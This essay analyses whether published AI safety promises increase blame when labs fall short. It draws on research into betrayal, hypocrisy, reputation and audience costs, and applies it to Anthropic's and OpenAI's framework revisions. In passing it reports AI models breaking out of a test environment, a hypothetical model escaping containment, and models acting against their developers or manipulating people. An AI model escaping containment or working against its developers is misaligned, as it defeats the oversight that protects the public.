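In *Betrayal Aversion* (2008), Bohnet, Greig and colleagues measured people's dislike of being betrayed in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. Some participants decided whether to trust another person, who could then treat them well or badly. Others faced a gamble with the same payoffs and probabilities, but chance determined the outcome. The researchers asked participants for the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would take the risk. For example, someone who would accept the gamble at 40 percent but trust another person only at 50 percent required ten extra percentage points to risk betrayal. Participants were less willing to take the risk when another person decided the outcome.

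The experiment measured trust beforehand, not blame afterwards, so it is only indirect evidence about the hypocrisy penalty. It gives some reason to think that people who feel betrayed by one promise will want better odds before relying on the next. That reluctance can be useful, since Aimone and Houser (2011) found in *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* that groups with betrayal-averse members had more reciprocity and more profitable exchanges than groups without them. This somewhat supports critics who say that anger at broken promises helps people rely on one another.

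Most of the lapses described so far don't fit the idea of betrayal very well. A safety test that finishes three days late briefly fails to protect people, but it doesn't hurt them. A test that itself causes harm is much closer to betrayal, as when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July 2026.

### When a mistake looks like dishonesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, tested how much the explanation for a failure matters. They asked business students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant and showed them a filmed interview in which the recruiter mentioned an allegation that the applicant had understated a client's capital gains on a tax return. In one version, the allegation was that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, and in the other, that she had done it on purpose.

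A pilot study recorded 71 students' opinions just before and just after they heard the allegation. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Rating | Accused of not knowing the rules | Accused of doing it on purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 5.64, falling to 2.68 | 5.57, falling to 3.68 |
| Integrity | 5.32, falling to 3.51 | 5.11, falling to 2.14 |
| Likelihood of hiring her | 5.28, falling to 3.26 | 4.84, falling to 2.00 |
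| Willingness to take a risk on her | 3.91, falling to 2.43 | 3.63, falling to 2.15 |

The accusation of dishonesty reduced her chances of being hired by 2.84 points, compared with 2.02 for the accusation of ignorance. But both accusations reduced willingness to take a risk on her by 1.48 points. The students had heard only an unproven allegation, and even the milder one hurt her prospects considerably.

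Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to what people think a single act can prove. Someone skilled can still have a bad day, so one poor performance isn't strong evidence of incompetence. But people assume that an honest person would not cheat at all, so one dishonest act seems to prove that someone is dishonest. Later good behavior does little to change that judgment, because a dishonest person would also behave well while being watched.

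Nobody in this experiment broke a promise, so applying the results to AI labs requires assuming that a promise makes people more likely to blame a failure on dishonesty. That is plausible for a published deadline, because the lab can't claim it didn't know the date. In an invented example, 20 percent of people see a late test as dishonest if the lab promised nothing, and 60 percent do if it published a date. Given the falls in the pilot study, the average loss on the hiring question would be 2.18 points without the promise and 2.51 points with it. The promise would make the damage about 15 percent worse, but most of the damage would come from the failure itself.

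The main experiments added the applicant's reply. In the first, with 200 students, she either apologized and took responsibility or denied the charge and blamed office politics. After an apology, students rated their likelihood of hiring her at 4.56 if she was accused of ignorance and 3.57 if she was accused of dishonesty. After a denial, the difference disappeared, with ratings of 4.22 for ignorance and 4.45 for dishonesty.

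In the second experiment, 444 students also learned whether a state board had found her guilty. Those told that she was guilty and had apologized rated their likelihood of hiring her almost the same for ignorance (4.21) as for dishonesty (4.07). They rated her integrity much lower in the dishonest version (2.63 against 4.60), but they rated her competence higher (5.78 against 4.30), which may have made up for it. Customers might react similarly to an AI lab, trusting its word less but continuing to buy because they think its engineers are good.

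These results are less bleak than one of the researchers, Kurt Dirks, made them sound. WashU's *Removing the shadow of suspicion* quotes him as saying that trust is "very difficult to repair" once people attribute a breach to someone's integrity. The ratings of the job candidate's integrity fit that description, but the hiring decision after a proven offense and an apology does not.

When the board found the job candidate guilty of dishonesty, students rated her integrity about the same whether she had falsely denied it (2.72) or admitted it (2.63). Kim and colleagues concluded that the penalty for lying might be too small to deter it, though the lie did reduce her chances of being hired, from 4.07 to 2.82.

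Some of Anthropic's shortfalls are easier to blame on poor skill than others. The weak prompting in its 2024 tests sounds like a mistake, but the late narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard was deliberate. By the reasoning above, people should judge the narrowing more harshly if they see it as an evasion, even if it was less risky than the weak prompting.

### Virtue that looks like false advertising

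Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argue in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* that when someone condemns a misdeed and then commits it, people object mainly to the deception, rather than to weakness or inconsistency. Condemning others implies that you behave better than they do, which gives a hypocrite a good reputation they don't deserve.

Five studies tested the idea. In the first two, people took condemnation of a misdeed as a sign of good character, and found it more convincing than a direct statement such as "I don't do that". The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes an online study from this project in which 619 participants each read four scenarios. In the third study, participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who lied directly about their own behavior.

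The fourth study is the most useful for companies. It tested reactions to "honest" hypocrites, who condemned a misdeed but admitted that they committed it themselves. People did not judge them negatively, although their behavior contradicted their values. Jordan told ZME Science (2017) that people saw honest hypocrites as no worse than those who did the same thing and kept quiet. In the fifth study, people still judged hypocrites negatively when they admitted to an unrelated misdeed.

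If this applies to labs, a company could promise a high standard without being judged more harshly for hypocrisy, provided it admitted where it was falling short. A general statement that nobody is perfect wouldn't be enough. Timing probably matters too, because a lab that admits a problem only after the press finds it has already benefited from appearing to meet the standard.

Anthropic's old promise to pause is an intermediate case, because people who read its escape clause have less reason to feel deceived than people who heard only the promise.

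The study may not fully apply to safety frameworks, for two reasons. First, a framework is mostly a direct promise about the company's own conduct, while the study found harsher judgments of people who condemned others. This suggests that a lab would be judged more harshly if it also criticized its rivals for lacking safeguards. Second, the hypocrites in the study were already doing what they condemned. A lab that fully intended to keep a promise in 2023 and changed its mind in 2026 didn't misrepresent its intentions at the time, although it may have made them sound firmer than they were.

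Research on companies draws a similar distinction. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009) define corporate hypocrisy as people's belief that a company is not what it claims to be. In *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, Wagner, Korschun and Troebs distinguish two ways of reaching that belief. People may think the company deceived them, or they may only notice that it acted inconsistently.

*Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* reports six studies on companies whose claims of social responsibility conflicted with news about them. Some of the news concerned poor results, such as falling short of a goal. Other news suggested an ulterior motive, such as lobbying against environmental regulation while promising to tackle climate change. Both kinds led people to see hypocrisy, which led to harsh posts on social media. A lab that misses a safety goal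 could therefore face a similar backlash even if it had good intentions.

Not everyone reacts this way. *When the Private and the Public Self Don't Align* (Demasi and Voegtlin, 2022) argues that whether people see hypocrisy in a company's inconsistent conduct depends partly on their own dispositions. An online argument about a lab may therefore reflect who is taking part as much as what the lab did.

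### When a good record protects a company

Studies of real companies show whether any of this affects share prices and news coverage, but they usually look at a company's reputation or record of good works rather than its promises. A car maker can become known for reliability without ever publishing a commitment, so these studies can only suggest what might happen to a lab that broke one.

Some studies find that a good record works like insurance. *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) examines how shareholders fare when something bad happens to a company. Social responsibility activities aimed at society at large gave shareholders some protection, but those aimed at trading partners, such as customers and suppliers, did not. Godfrey and colleagues suggest that good works lead people to think well of a company and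 so judge it less severely when something goes wrong.

The protection may worsen the company's behavior. Luo, Kaul and Seo studied oil companies, which have to report both their spills and their foundations' donations. The Carlson School of Management reports that donations softened the stock market's reaction to a spill but were followed by more spills the next year. For every $100,000 donated, the later damage came to between $160,000 and $1.9 million. Luo called this a good deal for companies but not for society. The donations may not have caused the spills, since a company that expects trouble has more reason to donate, but either way they were a poor sign of how careful the company would be.

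Dylan Minor, of Harvard Business School, found more mixed results after distinguishing "contributions", which might build up moral credit, from "investments", which might improve what investors believe about the company. Companies with more investments saved an average of $1 billion in value when something went wrong, and things went wrong less often. Companies that relied on contributions lost value, possibly because people thought they were insincere, and things went wrong more often.

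Minor's results suggest that investors might excuse an accident at a lab whose safety work they could check. Announcing good intentions without doing the work would be closer to a contribution.

### When a good record makes things worse

Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, studied car recalls in the United States from 1975 to 1999 and found that recalls hurt highly reputed carmakers more in the market. They had tested two opposite predictions, that a recall might hurt a respected maker more because buyers expected better, or less because reputations are slow to change.

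Makers suffered less damage if few rivals had an equally good reputation, or if they specialized in a narrow range of products. A lack of equally reputable rivals could help Anthropic, which ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, because a customer who left over a broken safety promise would have trouble finding a lab with a better record.

A product can also have a reputation separate from that of the company that makes it. *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* (Majid and Rhee, 2018) found that company and product reputation can have contrasting effects after a recall. The effects of a scandal involving Claude might therefore depend on whether people had trusted the model or the company.

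News coverage seems to follow a similar pattern to the car recalls. *No News Is Good News* (Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee, 2012) found that the press was far more likely to report an oil company's spill if the company had an excellent record of social responsibility, and that the tone of the articles was no gentler. The study covered the 20 largest oil companies in the United States and several thousand spills from 2001 to 2007, most of them quite small, according to Wiglaf Journal's *Doing Good May Yield Bad Results*.

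Companies with very poor environmental records also got more coverage than those in the middle. Texas McCombs' *Why You're Unlikely to Hear About a Company's Bad Behavior* describes a seemingly conflicting study by Francisco Polidoro and colleagues. They looked at 113 major spills by 23 companies between 1985 and 2016 and found that the media were less likely to cover repeat offenders responsible for larger spills. Both studies might be right if a bad reputation makes a small spill newsworthy but another large spill from the same company seems like old news. A reputation for good conduct did not prevent media coverage in either study.

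The amount of coverage can matter as much as its tone. Stäbler and Fischer (2020), in *When Does Corporate Social Irresponsibility Become News*, examined 1,054 cases of corporate misconduct reported by 77 leading outlets in five countries. A prominent, strong brand could draw coverage from 39 percent more outlets than other brands. In the United States, the average case cost a company $321 million in market value, but investors reacted only if at least four widely read outlets reported it.

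A modest increase in coverage can therefore have a large effect. If three American outlets would report a lapse at an ordinary company, and a strong brand increased that by 39 percent, about four would report the same lapse at a well-known company, enough for the market to react. Many more people would know what the well-known company had done, even if the average reader were no angrier at it.

Much of that attention has nothing to do with promises, though. Stäbler and Fischer also found that 80 percent more outlets reported a domestic case when the brand was foreign, and that outlets were less likely to run negative stories about companies that advertised heavily with them. OpenAI and Anthropic would get plenty of coverage for a security failure even if they had never published a framework.

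*CSR as Reputation Insurance*, by Minor and Morgan, comes closest to finding a hypocrisy penalty outside laboratory experiments. It found that companies that did good in one part of the business and harm in another ended up with worse reputations than companies that did neither.

### What decides which effect wins

The conflict is easier to understand if we look at how closely each company's good record was related to what went wrong.

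| Study | What the company was known for | What went wrong | Effect of the good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey and colleagues | Good works for society at large | Various bad events | Protected share value |
| Luo, Kaul and Seo | Donations | Oil spills | Softened the market reaction |
| Rhee and Haunschild | Good cars | Car recalls | Increased the market penalty |
| Luo, Meier and Oberholzer-Gee | Social responsibility, especially environmental | Oil spills | Attracted more coverage |

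General goodwill helped in the first two studies, but a reputation closely related to the failure hurt in the other two. *CEO hypocrisy*, a manuscript on public anger over executives' pay, similarly predicts that people will condemn an executive more strongly if the company seems to be doing good in the same moral area, because the inconsistency is then obvious.

The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive. Two of the studies concern the stock market's reaction to something close to charity, and the last concerns newspapers. Minor and Morgan's result fits the pattern less well, because they found that good conduct in one area did not erase bad conduct in another. If the pattern is right, a lab's gifts to universities would help it a little after a dangerous model escaped, but a published promise to contain its models would hurt it.

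The severity of the failure probably also matters. *How media coverage of corporate social irresponsibility increases financial risk* followed 539 companies from 2008 to 2013 and found that negative coverage increased their financial risk. More severe stories had a larger effect, but only when widely read outlets reported them.

A promise can change the reaction to a minor failure more than the reaction to a very serious one, which would be widely known and would anger most people whether or not the lab had promised anything. A test that finished three days late, with nothing else wrong, would not be news unless the lab had published a deadline. Karnofsky therefore has some reason to worry about ordinary iteration, where the mistakes are small and a promise can be what makes them newsworthy.

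A specific promise could make a later failure look better or worse than a vague one would. A vague promise is hard to break, and Stelling and colleagues found that most safety frameworks are vague. But critics can quote a vague promise, such as one to "keep risks acceptable", after almost any accident. If a lab instead promises to test a model every six months, critics can prove that a test was late, but they can't so easily claim that the lab promised to prevent every kind of harm. None of the market studies separates precise promises from general good conduct, so they can't show which wording is safer for a lab.

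### An experiment on AI labs

No published experiment or survey appears to have tested whether an earlier promise makes people judge the same failure by an AI company more harshly. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by asking people to read a short news story about an invented lab. In every version, the lab would release a model before finishing a safety test, and the model would then help someone break into a company's computers. What the lab had said beforehand would differ between versions.

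| What the lab had said | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The blame for the failure alone |
| It takes safety testing very seriously | Whether a vague claim adds blame |
| It will finish this test before every release | Whether a specific promise adds more |
| The same promise, with an admission that it has missed tests before | Whether candor removes the penalty |
| It will never sell customers' data | Whether a promise about something else protects it |

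Half the readers in each group would learn that staff had misread the schedule, and the other half that managers had skipped the test to release the model sooner. If the promise adds blame only when managers skipped the test, it does much less harm to a lab that makes an honest mistake than pessimists think. A second experiment could vary the harm caused by the failure, from none to a hospital having to close. It would take a separate test to show whether people react differently when a lab openly changes its promise beforehand.

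The researchers would need about 390 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect (a difference of one fifth of a standard deviation between two groups). Testing whether a promise adds more blame for a deliberate failure than for an accidental one means comparing two differences, so they would need about 780 people in each of four groups to detect an effect of the same size.

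They should also ask some people to rate the lab before they hear about any failure. Suppose people rate a lab without a promise at 50 out of 100 and a lab with one at 56, and that after the failure the ratings are 40 and 38. The promise nearly doubles the drop, from 10 points to 18, but the lab that promised ends up only 2 points below the other. If a lab cared only about these ratings, it would do better to promise as long as its chance of failing was below 75 percent, because promising gains it 6 points if it succeeds and loses it 2 if it fails.

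The same problem affects the evidence from car recalls. Rhee and Haunschild found that respected carmakers suffered a larger penalty after a recall, but a respected carmaker could lose more and still be better off than a rival that was never respected.

The ratings would have to come from people whose decisions matter to labs, such as safety researchers choosing between job offers, companies choosing a model and officials deciding how much to rely on a lab's tests. A sample of the public could show whether the penalty exists, but labs may care more about these groups, who are also more likely to have read the promise. Everyone in the experiment would have read it minutes earlier, whereas most newspaper readers would never have heard of it, so the experiment would probably overstate the penalty among the public as a whole.

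## Whether audiences forgive a change made for good reasons

Participants in the hypocrisy experiments judged people who had done something wrong. A lab that rewrites a promise because it has become harmful may have done nothing wrong, so outsiders might blame it less, or not at all. If they blame it just as much, labs have a reason to keep bad promises, but labs have little reason to keep good ones if outsiders excuse every change that comes with an explanation.

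### What it should cost to back out

People use a commitment device to make their own promise harder to break, so that others will believe it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy knows that the army will have to fight. A lab that publishes a safety promise can still retreat, but it has given outsiders grounds to blame it if it does.

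The more a lab stands to lose by abandoning a promise, the more safely people can rely on that promise, but the harder it is for the lab to drop one that turns out to be wrong. Economists call this the trade-off between credibility and flexibility.

The size of the penalty matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab would gain 5 units by breaking a promise that has merely become inconvenient, and would avoid a loss of 20 units by breaking one that has become harmful.

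| Penalty for any break | Inconvenient promise | Harmful promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lab breaks it | Lab breaks it |
| 10 | Lab keeps it | Lab breaks it |
| 30 | Lab keeps it | Lab keeps it |

Any penalty between 5 and 20 gives the best result, as long as outsiders impose the same penalty every time. They don't have to judge the lab's reasons. But this works only if the 20 represents harm to the public and not just lost revenue.

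Outsiders can do better if they recognize good reasons at least some of the time. Suppose the penalty is 30, but outsiders waive it whenever they accept the lab's explanation. A lab whose promise is harmful will break it if it expects to be believed more than one time in three, because the average penalty then falls below 20. A lab whose promise is only inconvenient will keep it unless it expects to fool outsiders more than five times in six. So outsiders can forgive without being especially shrewd, provided that they reject bad excuses reasonably often.

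### Escape clauses in economics

In some economic models, the rules set a cost for retreating from a commitment. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a government that appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than it is. If the government could overrule the banker freely, nobody would expect inflation to stay low. If it could never do so, the banker would respond too little to a severe economic shock. Lohmann showed that the government does best by keeping the power to overrule at a limited cost. The banker then acts independently in normal times and, in extreme ones, gives way just enough that overruling isn't worth the cost to the government.

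Rosendorff and Milner (2001) applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*. Governments that sign a trade agreement don't know when a struggling industry at home will demand protection. An escape clause lets them suspend their obligations temporarily, which makes them more willing to sign. Using the clause has to carry some penalty, or governments would invoke it whenever an industry complained. By accepting the penalty, a government also shows its partners that it means to return to the agreement.

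The old obligation applies again when a government's temporary protection ends. But when a lab rewrites its safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, the old promise is gone, and there is usually no date on which outsiders can check whether the lab has gone back to it.

These models leave out an important difficulty for AI labs, which is that outsiders often can't see the reason for a change. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models someone who is tempted to spend too much but may also have a real need for money that nobody else can observe. A rule that allows extra spending only when the need is real would be useless, because the person could always claim to have one. The best arrangement in the model always includes a minimum level of savings. Under some conditions, that minimum is the only rule needed, and the person can choose freely above it.

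Anthropic's promise to keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3 sets a minimum, so the company can replace one filter with a better one without having to persuade anyone that its motives are good. Outsiders still have to work out whether the new filter is as robust as the old one.

### Leaders who back down

Political scientists have tested how people respond when a leader backs down from a public commitment, mostly in foreign policy. They call the resulting loss of support an audience cost.

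Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbor. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use force but then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat, although the United States stayed out in both versions. The gap was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

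In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager points out that Tomz didn't compare this penalty with the penalty for going to war. In the earlier example's terms, Tomz had measured something like the 10 but not the 20, and both are needed to tell whether a leader will carry out a threat. Trager's own survey experiments therefore measured approval of the president after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

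In *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, Levendusky and Horowitz (2012) found that a president who backed down lost considerably less support after explaining that new information had changed the decision. This is the closest experimental parallel to a lab that says it has learned something since it made its promise.

A vaguer reason can also work. *Is There a Trump Effect?* (Evers and colleagues, 2019) varied whether the president in the story was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or unnamed. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty for backing down by saying that it was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this. This is encouraging for an honest lab, but any president can say that a decision serves the national interest. The experiments show that people respond to reasons, but not that they can tell a good reason from a bad one.

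Kertzer and Brutger (2016) asked how much of the penalty comes from inconsistency. When a president makes an empty threat, people might dislike the threat of war as well as the failure to follow through. To separate the two reactions in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, they added a version of the story in which the president carried out the threat, and compared it with the others. They concluded that earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, because some of the disapproval was for making the threat.

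Something similar may have happened to Anthropic. Habryka, for example, thought the company was right to abandon its old policy but should never have published it. A survey comparing only a lab that broke a promise with one that never made it would count this kind of criticism as dislike of inconsistency.

Most safety promises are promises not to do something, so the nearest parallel is a president who promises to stay out of a war. In one experiment, a president who entered a war after making that promise lost support, but less than one who failed to carry out a threat. The researchers took this as strong evidence that people dislike inconsistency in itself. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs*, a later replication, concluded, however, that the importance of inconsistency may be overstated or may depend on the period and context.

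*The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) gives another reason for doubt. It looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders tended to avoid threats too clear to back out of, and the public cared more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matched the leader's words. Defenders of the theory can reply that leaders avoid clear threats because they fear the penalty, in which case a large penalty would rarely show up in the record. Any attempt to judge the penalty for AI labs by counting scandals has the same problem, since most labs have kept their promises vague.

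### From voters to specialists

People who follow AI safety policies closely differ from a sample of American voters, and it isn't obvious whether they would be more forgiving.

*Promises or Policies* (Chaudoin, 2012) gives a reason to think some audiences would forgive a lab that changes a safety commitment for good reasons. In its survey experiment, people with strong opinions about trade restrictions reacted only mildly to learning that their leader had broken a trade agreement, while people without strong opinions reacted much more negatively. Those who care a lot about a policy seem to judge a leader mainly by whether they like the result.

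Some specialists judge safety frameworks this way. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new text "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". It praised the clearer structure and the attention to models that might act inside the company against their developers' intentions. But it complained that the sections on safeguards were so vague about how certain OpenAI had to be that they weren't much of a commitment.

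The reaction to Anthropic's rewrite fits less well, because some critics who agreed with dropping the old rule still thought the company should lose credibility. One likely reason is that they, or people they knew, had relied on the promise, while the voters in Tomz's story were bystanders to a threat against a foreign government.

Specialists are also better able to find out that a company has backed down. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs depend on a free press, because otherwise the public has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's foreign policy succeeded. Researchers tell participants in an experiment about the retreat, but an AI lab's customers may never hear about it.

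Specialists can also dispute a lab's explanation. In most of these experiments, participants hear the leader's reason and then give their opinion, but a lab's announcement may meet a detailed rebuttal within hours, which should make weak excuses less effective among people who read it. But specialists can't vote a chief executive out, so the penalty they impose may be small even if they judge the reasons accurately.

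### OpenAI's adjustment clause

When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it said in the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

The full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also covers a rival that has developed such a system without releasing it. But the conditions are fairly demanding. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it can then adjust its safeguards only in the same area of capability. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

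Outsiders can more easily check OpenAI's reason for changing a commitment when that reason lies partly outside the company. If OpenAI says that a rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, independent testers can try the model themselves. Few people can check a claim that OpenAI's own private tests changed its mind, and a claim about a rival's unreleased model would also be much harder to check.

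The announcement would also embarrass OpenAI, which is some of the penalty that Rosendorff and Milner thought an escape clause needs. But OpenAI would not have to compensate anyone or set a date for restoring the old safeguards.

The weakest part is the minimum level of protection, because it depends on how protective the rival is. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90 percent of attempts to misuse a model and a careless rival's stopped 20 percent, OpenAI could lower its own to 30 percent and still be more protective than the rival. Only OpenAI's judgment about the overall risk would prevent this, and once the rival's model was widely available, OpenAI could argue that its own model added little risk. Williams and Freund saw the same temptation in Anthropic's old escape clause.

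OpenAI may not always need the clause to accept weaker safeguards, either. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A rival's carelessness could therefore make weaker safeguards seem acceptable in an ordinary release decision, with no formal adjustment to announce. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it may summarize or redact it.

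### Reasons that outsiders can check

Most revisions have nothing to do with a rival, so outsiders depend on the company to explain them. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish changelogs, which at least prevent them from replacing an old rule unnoticed. How much a changelog reveals about the company's motives depends on its entries.

According to one entry in its 2025 changelog, OpenAI had been checking its safeguards by repeating its capability tests on a model with the safeguards switched on. The company called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a more thorough assessment of each safeguard. Experts in model testing can judge whether the change is an improvement without knowing OpenAI's motives.

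The entry on persuasion is less helpful. OpenAI stopped using the framework to cover the risk of its models manipulating people, a change that Fortune described as making mandatory testing voluntary. The changelog lists the other policies that will cover persuasion and five criteria a risk must meet to be tracked under the framework, including being measurable and severe. It doesn't include which of the criteria persuasion fails, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI had learned that the risk was smaller than it thought or wanted to stop testing for it.

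Anthropic's changelog describes several small revisions in detail, but its entry for the February 2026 rewrite is two sentences and a link to a separate public explanation of the reasons. Someone who read only the changelog would learn more about the small revisions than about the largest change in the policy's history.

Even a full explanation can make motives harder to judge. *Justifying Dissent* studies people who give a reason for expressing an unpopular opinion, such as a credible new study. The reason gives listeners another explanation for what the person said, so they are less sure that the speaker holds extreme views. An explanation in a changelog may protect a lab in the same way, whether or not it was the real reason for the change. Outsiders learn more from a reason that would be hard to give if it weren't true, such as test results that others can reproduce.

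Audiences can also look at whether a company's changes mostly tighten or loosen its rules. If honest learning were equally likely to lead to either, the chance that at least nine out of ten revisions would loosen the rules is only about 1 percent. But a company that began with overambitious rules, as Karnofsky says Anthropic did, would have honest reasons to loosen them more often.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision loosened one commitment and added another. The company must now show completely unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. It explained that some of the information was very sensitive and that the company was growing. It must also now disclose in general terms when it redacts something from the public version. This addition makes the revision look less like a simple retreat, although the new requirement changed little in practice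 because Anthropic's previous report already met it.

### Giving notice

As earlier sections described, a revision looks much worse if it comes just before the company needs it. A notice period would address this, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises one. Anthropic only has to publish a new edition of its policy by the day it takes effect, and OpenAI's procedure for updating its framework doesn't mention notice.

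If a lab had to announce any loosening of its rules three months in advance, but could tighten them immediately, outsiders would have less reason to suspect it of evading them. It would often have to announce the change before it knew whether its next model would meet the old rule. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. Under a three-month notice requirement, it would have had to meet the old standard, postpone the release or admit a lapse.

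Advance notice also gives people who relied on the old rule time to object or change their plans, but it keeps a harmful rule in force for longer. If keeping the promise in the first example causes a loss of 20 spread evenly over a year, waiting three months causes a loss of 5. A lab could reduce that loss by allowing urgent exceptions, though it would then need someone outside the company to decide what was urgent.

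OpenAI's current rewrite shows why the date matters. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. The framework also said OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

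OpenAI said signals from its upcoming models showed that it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework. It may well have learned this from Astra and the July break-in. But it was defining its new controls while it decided which Astra work could resume. Outsiders had no standard that predated the model for judging whether the controls were strict enough.

### Separating firm duties from goals

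A lab can also make its revisions easier to judge by saying in advance which of its statements are binding commitments and which are goals. Outsiders can then treat a changed goal as ordinary iteration unless they see signs of evasion. They have better grounds to penalize the lab heavily for breaking a binding commitment, because it could have called that commitment a goal and chose not to.

OpenAI covers its legal requirements and its own practice in separate documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements such as those in the European Union's AI Act, while the *Preparedness Framework* describes the company's evolving practice, including where it goes beyond the law. OpenAI can therefore revise its practice without appearing to rewrite its legal duties. But the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so a reader checking whether OpenAI has changed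 its mind has to compare the right texts.

Anthropic uses an intermediate arrangement for the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports. It must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy changes, usually in its next report. The company can therefore correct a safeguard without breaking its word, as long as it explains the change publicly. It must also make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk.

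The danger in separating duties from goals is that a lab may put everything difficult among the goals. Outsiders could then easily tell when the lab had broken a promise, but only because it had promised so little. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic could have retained more unconditional commitments in its new policy. They suggested minimum staffing or spending for the safety goals in its Roadmap, and required board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability.

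A heavy penalty for breaking a promise makes more sense when a lab has promised to ask its board to approve a dangerous model, or to pay enough people to work on security, than when it has promised to pause. A pause could become harmful if less careful rivals carried on, so a lab may one day have a good reason to abandon it. It is much harder to think of a situation in which keeping either of the other promises would make the public worse off.

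## Whether the threat of blame leads to hiding or to repair

A lab that rewrites a promise has to publish the new text, so outsiders at least learn that something has changed. But if staff discover that they skipped a test the lab had promised to run, outsiders may not know about it, and the lab can choose whether to tell them.

### A lab that finds its own lapse

In a simple model, a lab that discloses a lapse loses an amount D in trust and business. If it hides the lapse, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it loses a larger amount, H, because it must also answer for the cover-up. If the chance of discovery is q, the average loss from hiding is qH. A lab that cares only about its own losses discloses when D is less than qH.

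| What the lab had said | Cost of disclosing (D) | Average cost of hiding (qH) | What the lab does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in public; the test was an internal rule | 10 | 0.3 × 40 = 12 | Discloses |
| It would run the test | 16 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 | Hides |
| It would run the test, and outsiders are better at finding out | 16 | 0.5 × 50 = 25 | Discloses |

The promise raises the penalties for both an admission and a cover-up, because the lab has now broken its word as well as skipped a test. But the lab is certain to face the extra 6 if it admits what it did, and has only a 30 percent chance of facing the extra 10 if it keeps quiet. At that rate of detection, a promise makes hiding more attractive unless it adds at least 3.3 times as much to the penalty for a cover-up as to the penalty for an admission.

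The same promise can make the lab more careful. Suppose better record-keeping costs 2.5 and reduces the chance of a skipped test by 0.2. Before the promise, the lab lost 10 from a skipped test, so better records would have saved it 2 on average, less than they cost. After the promise, the lab loses an average of 15 when it hides a skipped test, so better records save it 3 on average and it adopts them.

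So one promise can produce both more care and more hiding, and outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of each it had produced. If the chance of skipping a test falls from 50 to 30 percent, a hundred labs like this one would have 30 failures instead of 50. The public would have heard about all 50, but would now hear about only the 9 hidden failures that came out. Known failures would therefore fall by 82 percent, while actual failures would fall by 40 percent.

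A lab that hides a lapse may still repair it, if only because a second failure could expose the first. But other labs can't learn from a mistake they never hear about, and nobody outside the lab can check the repair.

### Easier terms for labs that own up

Better detection could get the lab in the example to disclose, and so could going easier on labs that come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much easier. In their model, an authority can check only some of the people who may commit a harmful act. Someone who commits the act pays a penalty r if they report it, or a larger penalty s if they keep quiet and the authority checks them, which it does with probability p. People report when r is no more than ps, which is the same as the lab's rule with different symbols.

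If the fine for a violation is $1,000 and the authority checks one person in five, keeping quiet costs a violator $200 on average. Kaplow and Shavell would set the fine for people who report themselves at $200. Anyone considering a violation then expects to lose $200 either way, so no more people commit one than before. The authority saves money because it has to check only the people who haven't reported. People who dislike risk also gain, since they would rather pay $200 for certain than face a one-in-five chance of losing $1,000. Early reports can also limit the damage, as when a company promptly admits to a toxic spill.

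The authority still has to check a fifth of the people who say nothing. If it took the reports it receives as a reason to stop checking, people could stay silent without risking a penalty, and they would stop reporting.

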